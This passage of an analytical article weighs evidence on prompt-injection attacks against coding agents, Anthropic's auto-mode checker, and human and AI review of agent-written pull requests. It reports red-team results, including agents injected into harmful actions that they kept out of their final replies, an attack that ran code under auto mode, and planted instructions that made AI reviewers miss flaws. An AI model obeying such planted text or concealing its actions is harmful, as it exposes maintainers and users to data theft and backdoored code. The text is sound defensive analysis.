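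Zero successes don't mean a zero success rate. If each of *n* attempts is independent, the highest success rate that would still produce no successes 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 720 attempts, the upper bound is about 0.4%. But these attempts are ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If a scenario nearly always gives the same result, the effective sample size is about 72, and the upper bound rises to about 4%.

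The true bound probably lies between these figures, and some evidence suggests it is nearer the higher one. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks on the same models. For the Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time, although only a small share of all the original attempts had succeeded, so success evidently depends more on the attack than on luck.

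The test is also weak evidence of how much the checker contributed. With no permission checks, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The OpenAI model better shows what a checker can do when an agent is easier to fool. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, so OpenAI's checker stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded. OpenAI had released a newer version of that checker by the time Anthropic published.

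The attacks had also been tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the comparison. A real attacker can tune against the version a project uses. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on weaker models seldom worked on stronger ones. None of the attacks taken from the weak open model Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on other models. If the newer Claude models are more robust than Opus 4.7, attacks tuned on it would probably do badly against them.

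Trajectory Labs ran both products with its own browser integration, without the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions, so Anthropic calls the results a measurement of the underlying model and not of a full deployment. OpenAI's model did worse on tasks where it operated a browser through screenshots, so 5.83% may overstate the risk for an agent that reads issues as text. Anthropic lists data theft, financial fraud and stolen logins as harms but doesn't mention flaws planted in code, so a perfect score would still leave most integrity attacks untested.

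### Whether a low success rate can replace a cut

Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote on Twitter that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results. He didn't see how any version could protect against a malicious package whose test instructions include an ordinary-looking setup step that steals data. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

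Earlier research supports his caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get around a model's rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence and kept revising them until the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences. Two methods of marking or repeating the user's instructions let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% once an automated search adapted the wording. Carlini also contributed to Anthropic's announcement, so the company knew about the problem.

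Those defences protected older models, and newer models resist attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and keep it out of the agent's final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the types of task, coding had the lowest rate, at 2.51%. The competitors could see the agent's conversation before the attack and knew which action to aim for, so a stranger filing an issue would usually have a harder time.

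Successes in the competition rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so a low success rate per attempt may not protect against an attacker who tries many times. Suppose a single attempt works 0.4% of the time, about the highest rate consistent with 720 independent failures. Someone who makes 200 different attempts then has about a 55% chance of at least one success. Anyone can subscribe to Claude Code, test attacks privately on a copy of the project and post only the one that works. Khan tested his attack on Cline's issue sorter this way.

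The best argument for Anthropic's position is that dropping a leg can fail too. Firewalls have gaps, and data can leave through an allowed website. A developer who accepts a sandbox with some unknown flaw may have no good reason to reject a checker with a small known one. But when a sandbox leaks, the developer can usually find the route and close it to every attack that uses it. A model's failures depend on wording, which the attacker chooses. An agent with no access to customers' reports can't leak them in any of those 200 attempts.

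Later in August, Willison described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that got code to run under auto mode. Rehberger reported that it worked in 80% of attempts. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison endorses Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no exposed credentials. Willison later accepted a reader's point that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions, but this distinction makes little difference to a developer deciding what an agent may access.

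For routine work, auto mode still looks better than a tired person clicking "approve". It is also a reasonable second layer for an agent that already lacks one of the legs. But the evidence doesn't yet justify relying on a checker alone to protect a session that combines customers' reports, strangers' issues and a public outlet.

### Reviewing the finished change

Unlike someone approving commands, a pull request reviewer makes one decision about a complete change, can run the tests, and can compare the code with the request in the issue. This review comes too late to prevent a leak, but integrity depends on the reviewer's endorsement of the change.

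Many agent-written pull requests show no sign that a person reviewed them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had some human participation. The 16% figure can understate human review, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting. It can also overstate it, because a comment such as "thanks" counted as human participation.

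People seem to review agents' work about as often as each other's. In repositories that had both kinds of pull request, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's (both totals include unreviewed ones). But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's.

There is less evidence on whether reviewers find the flaws. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 sessions of developers working with an AI assistant. Two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out, one by reading the code and the other by asking the AI whether anything else was wrong. The other 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), an automated scanner raised 853 warnings across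 675 agent-written pull requests, including some that maintainers had accepted. Scanners raise false alarms, so not all of these were real vulnerabilities.

AI reviewers can find many of the flaws that people miss. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 changes that had introduced security flaws into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL, all merged before anyone reported the flaw. Eight models each reviewed the changes without being told that anything was wrong, and found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. All eight missed the same 23 flaws. When a model missed a flaw, it had usually commented on the right file but misdiagnosed the problem. Such a comment could still lead a careful maintainer to the flaw, or send them after the wrong one.

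Those results can't show whether AI reviewers are better than people, because the sample contains only flaws that people missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also included bugs that people caught. Within its first five comments, the best AI reviewer identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before a merge and 64.2% of those that people found only after it. AI and human reviewers therefore each catch bugs that the other misses, whereas in Anthropic's study of single commands, people added almost nothing. The AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where a reviewer more often needed information from outside the change itself.

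Having both a person and an AI review the change helps only if the person reads it independently. The same paper cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. They found more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to the places it mentioned. A maintainer could reduce this effect by reading the change before opening the AI's comments.

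All these flaws were accidental. An attacker can choose where to hide a flaw and what to write around it, and misleading descriptions and code comments sometimes fooled AI reviewers even without an attack. In the *GitInject* tests, planted instructions made reviewers miss a flaw they had otherwise reported. None of these studies measured how often maintainers notice a flaw that a stranger planted through an agent, which is what a project would most want to know before relying on maintainers to review changes before merging.

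Time also limits supervision. If agents produce 25% more pull requests and maintainers have no more hours, each pull request gets 20% less attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that time pressure, trust in the agent and the importance of the task all affected how closely practitioners checked the agent's work. Each of these factors can help a planted flaw get through review, since the flaw can arrive in a minor fix from an agent that has been reliable for months.

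A small project can make better use of the attention it has. The Trail of Bits backdoor was in a lock file, which programmers rarely read. An ordinary script can flag every change to lock files, workflows and agents' instruction files, and block the merge until a maintainer has approved those lines separately. The script can't detect whether a new package is malicious, but it requires a maintainer to decide whether to accept it.
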